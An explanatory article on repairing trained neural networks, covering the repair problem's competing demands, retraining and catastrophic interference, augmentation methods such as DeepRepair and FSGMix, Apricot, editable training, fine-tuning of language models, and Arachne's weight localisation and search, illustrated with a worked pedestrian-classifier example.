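# Repairing deep neural networks: retraining, weight editing and distributed repair, and how repair differs from explanation

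## What it means to repair a trained network

Repairing a neural network means changing a trained network so that it correctly handles inputs it used to get wrong, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. The network might sort photographs, screen hospital treatment plans or write text. Engineers repair a network when training a new one from scratch would take too long or the original data are gone. Most of the research comes from software engineering. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collected 36 repair methods and found that 72% had appeared in venues for software engineering or formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

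Our example is an image classifier in a car that labels what a camera picture shows as a pedestrian, a rider (somebody on a bicycle or motorcycle) or a car. It occasionally mislabels a pedestrian.

The picture enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a series of *layers*, each made up of units called *neurons*. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer usually skips the non-linear function. It has one neuron for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses SqueezeNet, a compact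 image classifier, as its example. SqueezeNet has 18 layers and 727,626 weights, counting the constants, and it labels one photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that only two activations, h₁ and h₂, reach the last layer of the car's classifier, and that the layer computes

pedestrian score = 2h₁
rider score = h₁ + 1.5h₂

with the score for "car" too low to matter. A pedestrian wheeling a bicycle produces h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.8. The pedestrian score is then 2 and the rider score 2.2, so the label is wrong.

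Training, rather than a person, set the weight of 1.5. Training starts from random weights and runs labelled pictures through the network. A *loss* measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and the *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. For the pedestrian with the bicycle, raising the 1.5 by 0.1 would raise the rider score by 0.08 and increase the loss, so a training step on this picture would lower that weight. *Fine-tuning* continues this procedure from weights that are already trained, usually with a smaller set of pictures.

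### Failing inputs and passing inputs

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the classifier's answers on 3,000 test pictures, 1,000 for each true label.

| True label | Answer: pedestrian | Answer: rider | Answer: car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 930 | 52 | 18 |
| Rider | 41 | 940 | 19 |
| Car | 3 | 7 | 990 |

To repair the missed pedestrians, an engineer takes the 70 wrong answers in the first row as the *failing inputs*, F, and the 2,860 correct answers on the diagonal as the *passing inputs*, P. Suppose the repaired network gets 49 of the 70 right, a *repair rate* of 70%, but now gets 60 pictures from the diagonal wrong. Each of those 60 is a *regression*, and if the other errors are unchanged, accuracy over the whole table falls from 95.3% to 95.0%. The table also gives all errors equal weight, though some may matter more than others. If the car brakes for riders much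 as it does for pedestrians, the 52 pedestrians mistaken for riders matter less than the other 18 in the first row.

### The repair problem

Write θ for all the weights together and f_θ(x) for the network's answer to input x. Given θ, a set F of failing inputs x with their correct answers y, and a set P of passing inputs, the problem is to find new weights θ′ such that

1. f_θ′(x) = y for every failing input in F;
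2. f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every passing input in P;
3. the distance between θ′ and θ is as small as possible.

Without the first demand, the original network would count as its own repair. The second rules out networks that correct the failures by getting other cases wrong. A network that answers "pedestrian" to everything gets all 70 failing pictures right, but it also makes the car brake for every parked van. Some authors soften this second demand. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) requires only that accuracy on a set of benchmark cases stay at a given level, which allows regressions as long as other corrections make up for them.

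The third demand, that θ′ stay near θ, is meant to protect behaviour that P does not cover, since P is a finite list and the car will meet streets that nobody photographed. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) gives this reason for its "minimal patch requirement". However, keeping the weights close does not guarantee this protection. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that changing a single weight can alter a network's output everywhere, and that repairing a new failure can undo an earlier repair. They therefore measure the distance between the two functions, as the largest difference in output over all possible inputs, rather than the distance between their weights.

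Sotoudeh and Thakur also ask for generalisation, meaning that the repaired network should correctly handle other inputs that resemble those in F. A network that had memorised 70 photographs would meet the first two demands but be of no use in practice. One way to require more is to change the *specification*, the statement of what the repaired network must do. It can be a list of examples, as above, or a condition over a whole region of inputs. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's cases, the region is a line of images running from a clear picture of a digit to a foggy one, and the network must read the digit correctly at all of the infinitely many degrees of fog in between.

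### Why the demands conflict

Two more pictures show the problem. A pedestrian with no bicycle gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.1, and a rider half hidden behind a van gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.7. The classifier gets both right, the second one narrowly (2.05 for rider against 2 for pedestrian). Correcting the pedestrian wheeling the bicycle requires lowering the weight of 1.5 below 1.25, but the weight has to stay above about 1.43 for the classifier to keep getting the half-hidden rider right.

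Changing the other weights in the last layer doesn't help, because no setting of that layer satisfies both F and P. With h₁ fixed at 1, the gap between the two scores is a straight-line function of h₂, so it can change sign only once as h₂ rises. The correct answers at h₂ = 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 are pedestrian, rider and pedestrian, which requires two sign changes. The repair therefore has to change an earlier layer, where the weights affect the scores for every label, so it could also change how the network classifies the pictures of cars.

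The effects of changing an earlier layer are also harder to predict. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a ReLU network that has one input and three neurons in its middle layer. Changing one weight from 1 to 2 makes the output steeper over the range of inputs where that neuron is active. It also moves the start of that range from 1 to 0.5, so the weight now affects inputs it didn't affect before.

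In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a Fujitsu classifier that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. Their search scored each candidate set of weights by the share of failures it corrected plus a constant times the share of correctly classified inputs it kept correct. Raising the constant reduced regressions but also reduced repairs. When they allowed no regressions in either the training or the test data, they were left with about zero or one repaired picture, and some runs had hardly changed the weights.

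Some repairs do little damage. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, measured all three demands on networks of 433 weights that screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules. They planted a flaw in each of 18 networks, for instance by arranging the training data so that the network ignored one rule. Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, with the networks' original training schedule, repaired all 18. It broke a median of 3 correct decisions out of some 417,000, but changed 432 or 433 of the 433 weights. The language model Claude Opus 5.5, which read and rewrote the weights without any training, repaired 16 of the networks by changing a median of 3 weights, and 14 of those repairs broke no correct decision in the test set. The repairs may have done so little harm partly because small networks have spare neurons.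 In four pilot networks, the language model rebuilt the missing rule out of twelve neurons. Eleven of these had been active on fewer than 3% of requests, so changing their weights could affect few other decisions.

In the same experiment, whether a repair was "close to θ" depended on how distance was measured. Counted by the number of weights changed, the language model's repairs were far closer to the original than fine-tuning was, but some of the new weights were as large as 20 million. Every edit that wrote weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which engineers often use for speed. In most of these failures, the network let every request through, including those that a physicist should have seen.

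### Bugs in code and faults in networks

A bug in ordinary software is in a line that somebody wrote. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than", a colleague can find the line and correct it, and the correction also shows what had gone wrong. The classifier has no such line. Its weight of 1.5 is the result of many small adjustments, made over all the training pictures and together with every other weight, and it is wrong only in the sense that the classifier gets some pictures wrong. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) write that people commit faults in code, whereas the misbehaviour of networks emerges, and developers expect some of it. They leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a "fault".

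Nobody can therefore compile a catalogue of real faults with known causes for testing repair tools, so researchers plant damage instead. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, had an AI agent hide two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks, touching at most 3% of the weights, and asked other agents to restore performance. The researchers know exactly which weights changed, but they score only what the repaired network does, not whether the old values came back. Many of the bugs reorder neurons, and a network computes the same function with its neurons in a different order, so even a planted fault has no unique location in the weights. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, similarly found that fitting the weights by gradient recovered accuracy in damaged models that answer questions about pictures, but changed nearly every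 weight it was free to edit and returned almost none to its original value.

### Repairing the model or the program that trains it

A network's faults can sometimes be traced to specific lines in the program that trains it. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) studies mistakes that developers make in that program, such as choosing an unsuitable activation function or setting the learning rate (the size of each training step) too high. Their later study, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), lists 16 types of mistake, including a wrong loss function and a missing layer. The remedy is to edit the program and train again. AutoTrainer, a tool for this kind of repair, monitors a training run for symptoms such as gradients that shrink towards zero, then tries standard fixes one at a time as training continues.

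Fixing a training program is a different problem from model repair, with a different test of success. The 2023 study counts a fault as fixed when overall performance improves by a statistically significant amount, without specifying which inputs' outputs must change and which must stay the same. Model repair starts from the trained weights and is judged on particular inputs. You et al. leave AutoTrainer out of their comparison for this reason. If the car's classifier does badly on everything, its training program is the place to look, but if it does well in general and badly on people wheeling bicycles, the program may not be at fault. Sohn et al., in turn, do not expect their weight-changing method to fix a network whose architecture is wrong for its task.

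### Three levels of repair

You et al. sort model repair methods into levels by how much of the network they act on. Each level is based on a different guess about where the fault came from.

*Model-level* methods, 11 of the 36, assume that the training data was inadequate. They retrain or fine-tune the whole network on added or better chosen examples, which for the car would mean more pedestrians with bicycles. Another 11 are *layer-level* methods, which assume that a particular layer is badly learned or badly structured and often use formal verification to compute a correction for it. The remaining 14 are *neuron-level* methods, which attribute the failures to particular neurons. They usually begin with *fault localisation*, ranking weights or neurons by how likely they are to have contributed to the failures, and then search for better values for those ranked highest. DistrRep, the 2023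 method behind the term *distributed repair*, is a neuron-level method that makes separate fixes for separate kinds of error and merges them into one network.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Fu and Li's method counts as layer-level, yet it leaves every existing weight unchanged and adds a small network that acts almost only in the faulty region. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses only two groups, methods that work through data and those that work on the model's internals.

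A newer approach fits none of the levels well. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that language models can read a network's weights and rewrite them directly, without gradients. Their model, GPT-6 Astra, edited 0.016% of the weights of a small language model that tended to get stuck in loops, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same technique on their clinical networks. On Faro and colleagues' 42 damaged networks, the best of 19 AI models recovered an average of 80% of the lost performance, and the second best recovered 49%.

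### Repair and explanation

An explanation of a network is an account of why it behaves as it does. It succeeds if it is accurate, even if nobody changes the network's weights.

A repair is judged by how the network behaves afterwards, while an explanation is judged by whether it is true. Test pictures can show whether the classifier now recognises people wheeling bicycles, but not whether the engineer was right about why it failed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a search can find an edit that raises a score without any understanding of the network.

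## Repair by retraining

Retraining requires less understanding of a fault than other kinds of repair do. An engineer needs inputs that the network gets wrong, the right answer for each, and computing time. The gradient then determines which weights change and by how much.

### From failing pictures to a repaired network

The engineer starts by collecting failing inputs. For the car, these are pictures of people wheeling bicycles that the classifier labelled "rider", and somebody has to label them correctly. There are usually too few, so the engineer gets more by searching unlabelled recordings for similar scenes or by altering pictures that already have labels (*data augmentation*). HUDD, one of the methods that You and colleagues compare, groups the failing pictures by what happens inside the network and looks for new pictures that resemble each group.

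The engineer then mixes the failing inputs with passing ones, decides how much each set should count in the loss, and trains. Training can start again from random weights, but that takes as much computation as the original training and produces a different network, which may make new mistakes. Fine-tuning from the existing weights takes less computation and tends to stay closer to the old behaviour.

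Each pass through the data produces a slightly different network, and the engineer will also want to try several learning rates. The engineer chooses among the resulting networks by comparing them on *validation* data, pictures not used in training. The chosen network is then scored on *test* data, pictures not used in training or choosing. The validation score would be too high to serve as the final score, because the best of many candidates on any one set of pictures does well partly by luck.

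Research on repair has often skipped this step. Zhang and Chan (2021) complain in *Plum* that most experiments use the test data for validation. Yet their own method, which tries several repair strategies and ranks them, finally picks the candidate with the highest test accuracy. By contrast, You and colleagues used separate data for each purpose. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, they used 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation, 5,000 as a source of failures to repair and 5,000 for the final test.

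### How much the failures should count

Write ℓ(x) for the network's loss on input x. Retraining for repair minimises

L = (average of ℓ over P) + λ × (average of ℓ over F)

where λ sets how much the failing inputs count. For a classifier, ℓ is usually the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 95% gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3.

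Suppose the engineer has 10,000 pictures, of which 40 fail. The network gives the right label a probability of 5% on each of those 40 and 95% on each of the other 9,960. The unweighted average cross-entropy loss is then about 0.063. Raising the 40 failures to 95% would lower it by only 0.012, and letting the other pictures slip from 95% to 94% would cancel about nine tenths of that gain. Training also works through the data in small random batches, and with 128 pictures to a batch, about 60% of the batches would contain no failing picture.

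The plain average amounts to setting λ to 40/9,960, or about 0.004. With λ = 1, the 40 failing pictures together count as much as the 9,960 passing ones, so each failing picture counts as much as 249 passing ones. Correcting the 40 would then lower L by 2.95, so L would still improve if the average loss on the passing pictures rose from 0.05 to 2.9, which would mean getting most of them wrong. A large network seldom has to sacrifice the passing pictures like this, because it has enough weights to memorise the 40 failures, but memorising them doesn't help it recognise pedestrians with bicycles in new pictures. A large λ also magnifies labelling mistakes. At λ = 10, one wrong label in F counts as much as 2,490 right ones in P. No formula gives the best λ, so the engineer has to try several values and count repairs and regressions on the validation data.

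### Catastrophic interference

The loss must include P because a network that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned from old ones. Psychologists call this *catastrophic interference*, and machine-learning researchers often call it catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved the number 1, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums that involved the number 2. After one round of the new sums, it no longer answered the old ones correctly.

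This happens because different inputs share weights. In the car's classifier, the weight of 1.5 has to fall below 1.25 for the classifier to get the pedestrian with the bicycle right, but stay above about 1.43 for it to get the half-hidden rider right. Suppose training adjusts only this weight, with a learning rate of 0.1, and sees only the pedestrian. After two steps the weight is 1.41 and the classifier gets the rider wrong. It takes six steps to get the pedestrian right.

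The same thing happens with many weights at once. If g_F is the gradient of the loss on a failing input and g_P the gradient on a passing one, a small training step of size η on the failing input changes the loss on the passing input by about −η(g_P · g_F). When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on the passing input rises. A training step on F alone does not use g_P. If the half-hidden rider is in P, its gradient opposes the change, and the solution has to come from the earlier layers. Pictures missing from P contribute no gradient, so the loss on them can still rise.

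In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) forced an image classifier to change its answer for one picture at a time. Most of the errors this introduced were on other pictures of the same class. For the car, a hasty correction to how it classifies one pedestrian would mainly endanger other pedestrians.

### Making more failures out of a few

Fine-tuning a network on a handful of failures teaches it only those particular pictures. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) is designed to avoid this when failures come from conditions such as fog, blur or sensor noise. It uses *style transfer*, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another while keeping its content. For example, it can add the fog from a failing picture to a clear training picture of a dog. The new picture still shows a dog, so nobody has to label it again.

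DeepRepair sorts the failing pictures into five clusters and gives priority to those near a cluster's centre as style references. It then applies up to three alterations in a row to a training picture. The first may be a style transfer, and the others are ordinary changes such as rotation. It mixes several altered versions and blends the result with the original. The loss is the cross-entropy on the clean picture plus a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean picture and two altered copies. The failing pictures supply only their style, so the network never trains on them directly.

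Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption and three networks. For each kind, they used 1,000 failures to repair the network and tested it on the rest, which numbered between about 3,600 and 27,000. On the simplest network, DeepRepair corrected 35% to 69% of these remaining failures, depending on the corruption, while AugMix, the general augmentation method it builds on, corrected 30% to 48%. On WideResNet, a more powerful network, AugMix did better than DeepRepair on at least eight of the 15 corruptions, so much of the benefit there came from varied training images of any kind.

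The test was also easier than a real deployment. All the failures were corrupted copies of the same 10,000 test photographs at five levels of severity, so copies of one photograph could appear in both the repair set and the held-back set. Style transfer also suits failures caused by a picture's appearance. A model that fails on a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle in good light fails because of the picture's content, and copying the picture's style would not produce more pictures of people with bicycles.

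*Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, describes FSGMix, which keeps a fixed list of alterations and learns how to combine them. The seven alterations are built from rotation, a contrast adjustment and the inversion of bright pixels, and an augmented picture is a weighted sum of the seven altered versions. For each failing picture, FSGMix keeps the network fixed and uses gradient descent to find mixing weights that make the network classify the mixture correctly. It then fits a probability distribution to the weights found for all the failures, draws new mixing weights from it to augment the training pictures, and fine-tunes the network on the results.

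The network in their experiment had failed on every test picture. After plain fine-tuning on 1,000 similar failures, it got 13.7% of them right, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. FSGMix reached 26.9%. When Ren and colleagues added the original training data, however, FSGMix scored 27.2% and AugMix 26.3%, so the learned mixing weights helped mainly when only the failures were available. They had also produced the failures with the same seven alterations that FSGMix uses for augmentation, which favours the method. You and colleagues cite both this paper and *DeepRepair* as examples of non-standard evaluation, in which test data are used for the repair or in place of validation data.

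### Learning from networks that got it right

*Apricot* (Zhang and Chan, 2019) repairs a network without new images. It builds on the observation that copies of a network trained on different parts of the data make different mistakes. If some copies get a case right that the faulty network gets wrong, their weights may indicate which way to move the faulty network's weights.

The method trains a set of submodels, each on a random subset of the training data. For every training example that the faulty network gets wrong, it separates the submodels that get the example right from those that get it wrong. For each layer it averages the weights of the first group into a matrix A and those of the second into a matrix B. Their later paper gives three rules for updating the faulty network's own weight matrix L:

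- L + αA
- L + αA − βB
- L − βB

Here α and β are small constants. After the update, the method trains the network on the full training set for a while, then moves on to the next failing example.

Suppose the submodels that recognise the pedestrian with the bicycle have an average of 1.2 where the car's classifier has 1.5, and the other submodels have an average of 1.6. With α and β both at 0.1, the second rule gives 1.5 + 0.12 − 0.16 = 1.46, which is slightly closer to 1.2. The first rule gives 1.5 + 0.12 = 1.62, which is further away, because it adds a tenth of the 1.2 average instead of moving part of the way towards it. The training that follows has to correct such errors.

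Averaging weights also makes sense only if each neuron has roughly the same function in every submodel. Zhang and Chan make this more likely by starting all the submodels from the same partly trained network.

In the original experiment, Apricot raised the accuracy of five image classifiers by 0.35% to 2.81%, with an average of 1.45%. The method works through failing examples one at a time, but Zhang and Chan judged it by overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many of those examples stayed corrected.

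### Preparing a network to be corrected

DeepRepair, FSGMix and Apricot are all applied after a network has failed. Editable training, which Sinitsin and colleagues introduced, changes the original training so that later corrections do less damage. Each correction is ordinary gradient descent on one failing input, which stops once the network gives the right answer. The new step is to simulate such corrections during the original training.

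At each step, training picks a picture and a random label, and works out the weights θ̂ that the network would have after up to ten gradient steps towards that label. The loss is then

L = L_base(θ) + c_edit × max(0, e(θ̂)) + c_loc × KL(θ, θ̂)

The first term is the usual loss on the main task. In the second, e(θ̂) is positive while the corrected network still ranks another label above the correct one, so the term penalises corrections that fail. The third uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, to penalise corrections that alter the network's outputs for other pictures. Training computes the gradient of all three terms with respect to the original weights θ by backpropagating through the practice correction. Over time, it finds weights that can be corrected quickly with little harm elsewhere.

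On CIFAR-10, correcting one mistake in an ordinary network by plain gradient descent changed the error rate on the test pictures by 3.8 percentage points on average. Editable training reduced this change to 0.86 points and left accuracy before any correction almost the same. Part of the improvement came from using a better form of gradient descent and limiting it to one block of layers, which reduced the change to 1.77 points without any special training.

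Sinitsin and colleagues then tried photographs that ordinary classifiers almost always get wrong. Correcting one such error in a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, changed the error rate by 4.54 points. Fine-tuning the network beforehand to copy its own earlier answers reduced this change to 1.62 points, and the best version of editable training reduced it to 0.15. On a German–English translation model, editable training more than halved the loss of translation quality per correction.

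Including practice corrections in training made it about 2.5 times slower on CIFAR-10. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) notes that preparing an existing network this way also changes its weights, so the prepared network may not give the same answers as the original. Limiting these differences requires a second copy of the network in memory, and engineers have to repeat the preparation for every new model.

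### The case against retraining, and the reply

Critics object first to the amount of computation retraining requires. Sinitsin and colleagues developed their method because training from scratch after every mistake takes too much computation. Apricot keeps the existing network but is still slow, taking 227 hours to repair one CIFAR-10 classifier in tests by You and colleagues. But FSGMix took 13 minutes on the same classifier, so the objection applies much more to training many networks, or starting again, than to fine-tuning.

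The need for data is harder to avoid. Ren and colleagues point out that failures collected in use are a tiny part of the training data, and Zhang and Chan note that every additional picture needs a label. Retraining also needs a set of passing inputs broad enough to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour, which is a problem if the original data are gone.

Even with plenty of data, retraining guarantees nothing about any particular input, because it lowers the average error, which can fall while one dangerous mistake remains. *Arachne* (Sohn et al., 2019) supports its own search method with this argument, saying that retraining aims at general accuracy and may not fix a specific confusion between two classes. An engineer can raise λ for that confusion, but this causes more interference elsewhere.

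Defenders of retraining reply that a network's neurons work together, so a repair should adjust them together. Ren et al. argue that a few faulty weights affect the whole of a complicated network, so searching for them is futile. You et al. found that methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network raised accuracy by 0.17% on average, while methods that change selected neurons lowered it by 1.01%. They suggest that global adjustment preserves the "synergy" between neurons and that changing individual neurons disrupts it. But they did not measure how the neurons work together. The methods also differ in how much data and computing they use, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

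### Fine-tuning large models

Language models provide a test of this reply, since engineers regularly fine-tune them to correct particular answers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that researchers who had dismissed fine-tuning for this purpose were using it in an unusual way. They trained the model on each correction until it gave the right answer, then moved on to the next and never returned. When Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 corrections this way, it ended up getting 96% of the last 200 right but only 51% of the first 200. Using the same fine-tuning method but going through all 1,000 corrections repeatedly in shuffled order raised overall success from 75% to 99.7%.

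This is the interference that McCloskey and Cohen found, and ordinary training practice largely removed it. Larger batches also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities. With both changes, the method handled 100,000 corrections, and it also worked on a model with 72 billion weights. The corrections carried over less well to reworded questions. Before Yang and colleagues tuned which layer to train, the success rate on these questions ranged from 35% to 92%, depending on the model and the question set.

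In their experiments, fine-tuning all the weights, or several layers together, worked so poorly and harmed general abilities so much that they dropped it from the study. Training a single layer, or one weight matrix within it, worked better. The defenders' argument for adjusting everything at once may hold for small image classifiers with thousands of training pictures but fail for a large model that has to learn isolated facts.

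How much a large model forgets during fine-tuning is in dispute. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, since a stable average can hide many losses behind an equal number of gains. They also corrected for guessing. If a model scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training, their formula predicts that 1.3% of the questions will go from right to wrong by chance. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, less than earlier research had suggested, though it was greater for cultural knowledge than in other areas. But these were large, general training runs by model developers, whereas a repair with a few hundred examples of one fault is narrower. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized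 Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that even short fine-tuning on a small dataset should be expected to cause forgetting.

The training method also seems to affect how much a model forgets. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models, while doing at least as well on the new task. They traced the advantage to training on the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same advantage across dozens of training runs, and finds that the KL divergence between the new and old models predicts the amount of forgetting.

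*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal components of one Qwen model with 3 billion weights while it learned to answer science questions. The model learned faster with supervised fine-tuning, but this disrupted more of the components that its earlier abilities relied on. Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference between the two forms of training that they reported them together. But their models came from different developers with different data, so the controlled comparisons are better evidence about the effect of the form of training.

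An engineer who has only supervised examples can still reduce the damage. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* found that adding a KL penalty for drifting from the original model greatly reduced forgetting without slowing the new learning. When the original training data are unavailable, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) has the model generate substitute data to use as P. Such data can only preserve what the model already does, including unnoticed mistakes.

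## Finding suspect weights and searching for better values

Neuron-level methods change only the few weights that they rank as most suspect, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network. Arachne is the best-known example, and many later methods alter one or two of its steps. Sohn and colleagues designed Arachne to remove one kind of mistake, such as labelling cats as dogs, without collecting more training data. Its two versions choose and change the weights in different ways.

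### Scoring the weights

In the 2019 version, F holds between one and five failing pictures and P holds 200 passing ones. This version considers only the weights in the last layer, since a change to an earlier layer is likely to affect more of the network's answers. Each weight w connects a neuron in the layer before, with activation o, to the score for one label. Arachne gives it two scores, both computed on the failing inputs:

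- The *gradient score* is the size of ∂L/∂w, the gradient of the loss L for that weight.
- The *forward impact* is o × w, the amount that the weight adds to the label's score.

Arachne first keeps the weights with the highest gradient scores, 20 for each failing input. From these it takes the *Pareto front*, the weights that no other weight beats on both scores. Here are four invented weights:

| Weight | Value | Activation | Gradient score | Forward impact |
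|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 |

B beats C on both scores, so C is excluded. A has the highest gradient score and D has the highest forward impact. Only A has a higher gradient score than B, and A has a lower forward impact. The front is therefore A, B and D. D stays even though a small change to it would hardly affect the loss. Arachne doesn't add the two scores together, so it needs no rule for how much each should count.

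### Searching with a swarm

The 2019 version then looks for new values by *particle swarm optimisation*. A particle is one complete proposal, a list of values for the selected weights. Arachne creates 100 particles, drawing their starting values from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the last layer's weights. In each round it puts every particle's values into the network, runs the pictures in F and P, and gives the particle a fitness. Each particle then moves:

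new velocity = χ × (old velocity + r₁ × (own best − position) + r₂ × (swarm's best − position))

new position = position + new velocity

"Own best" is the fittest position this particle has reached, and "swarm's best" is the fittest position any particle has reached. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ lie between 0 and 4.1, and χ is about 0.73. Suppose a particle is at rest at 1.5, its own best value for some weight, while the swarm's best is 1.2 and r₂ is 1. Its velocity becomes 0.73 × (1.2 − 1.5) = −0.22, so it moves to 1.28. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if ten rounds in a row bring no improvement.

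The fitness of a particle is

(failures fixed + 1) / (loss on F + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1) / (loss on P + 1)

The counts reward the results the engineer wants, and the losses help the search when a change brings a picture closer to the right label without yet reaching it. But the formula can reward raising the network's confidence in answers that were already right more than it rewards fixing a failure. Suppose all 200 passing pictures stay correct with an average loss of 0.1, which makes the second term about 183. Reducing that loss to 0.09 adds 1.7 to the fitness, while fixing one of five failures and lowering the average loss on F from 2 to 1.5 adds less than 0.5.

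### Results for the 2019 version

Sohn and colleagues ran most of their tests on networks they had stopped training early, so that there would be plenty of mistakes to repair. When F contained a single picture, Arachne corrected it in 20% to 63% of 30 attempts, depending on the dataset. It never corrected the picture when the weights to change were picked at random from the last layer.

The CIFAR-10 network's most common mistake was to label cats as dogs. Given five such pictures at a time, Arachne reduced this mistake by 27.5% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data. It did so partly by making the network more likely to answer "cat", which also caused it to mislabel some dogs as cats. Over the 10,000 test pictures, the average patch corrected 106 answers and broke 98. Retraining the network on the pictures given to Arachne corrected 549 and broke 452. Retraining broke more answers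 in total and across more classes, but slightly fewer for each answer it corrected.

Sohn and colleagues also tried Arachne on a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, giving it 20 new failures one after another and keeping each successful patch. It fixed 15 of them, but accuracy on held-out pictures fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 more errors among 5,000 pictures. None of the 15 patches had caused errors on the 200 correctly classified pictures used in its own search, so a sample of 200 was too small to reveal the damage. They recommend such patches as a stopgap until the network can be properly retrained.

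### The later version

The version described in *Arachne* can select weights from any layer, which requires a different way of calculating forward impact. For a weight leading into a neuron, Arachne multiplies the weight's share of that neuron's total input by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that neuron.

To choose the weights, it computes both scores on the failing inputs and on an equal number of passing ones, then divides each failing score by one plus the corresponding passing score. Suppose that A in the table above has a gradient score of 0.8 on passing pictures and B has 0. A's combined score is then 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 and B's is 0.6/1 = 0.6, so B now ranks above A. Changing A would be risky because it matters almost as much to the right answers as to the wrong ones.

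*Differential evolution* replaces the swarm. It also keeps 100 proposals, but it makes new ones by combining old ones. For each proposal X, it picks three others at random and computes, for most of the selected weights,

new value = x₁ + s × (x₂ − x₃)

where s is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the three proposals have 1.4, 1.1 and 1.3 for some weight and s is 0.5, the new value is 1.4 + 0.5 × (1.1 − 1.3) = 1.3. The remaining weights keep their values from X. The new proposal replaces X only if its fitness is at least as high. As the proposals become more alike, the differences between them shrink, and so do the steps.

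The new fitness removes the reward for extra confidence. A correct answer counts as 1, whatever the network's confidence, and a wrong answer counts as 1/(loss + 1). Arachne adds the sum of these values over P to α times their sum over F, where α is a constant, usually 10.

In the first repair experiment, F was a random tenth of each network's test errors, regardless of type. Arachne corrected 9% to 13% of the errors in F. On CIFAR-10 it also made 3.1% of the previously correct answers wrong, leaving the network slightly worse overall.

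It did much better when F contained only one kind of mistake. On CIFAR-10 it corrected 83% of the cats labelled as dogs in the half of the test data used for the repair, and 71% of those in the other half. But with α at 10, accuracy on unseen dogs fell by 37 percentage points while accuracy on unseen cats rose by 40. With α at 1, dogs fell by only 3.8 points and cats rose by only 5.7. So α mostly sets how far the boundary between the two classes moves, and a car's engineer would have to decide how many missed riders to accept for each extra pedestrian recognised.

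*Arachne* also compares its method with Apricot, which borrows weights from networks trained on parts of the data. Over 15 combinations of network and mistake, Arachne corrected an average of 61.3% of the unseen errors of the targeted kind, while Apricot corrected 10.2%. Arachne took between 2 and 23 minutes per repair, and Apricot took from about an hour and a half to nearly ten hours. However, Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, and the experimenters adapted it to single mistakes and shortened its training to save time. Arachne's repairs lowered overall test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases, by up to 2.4 points.

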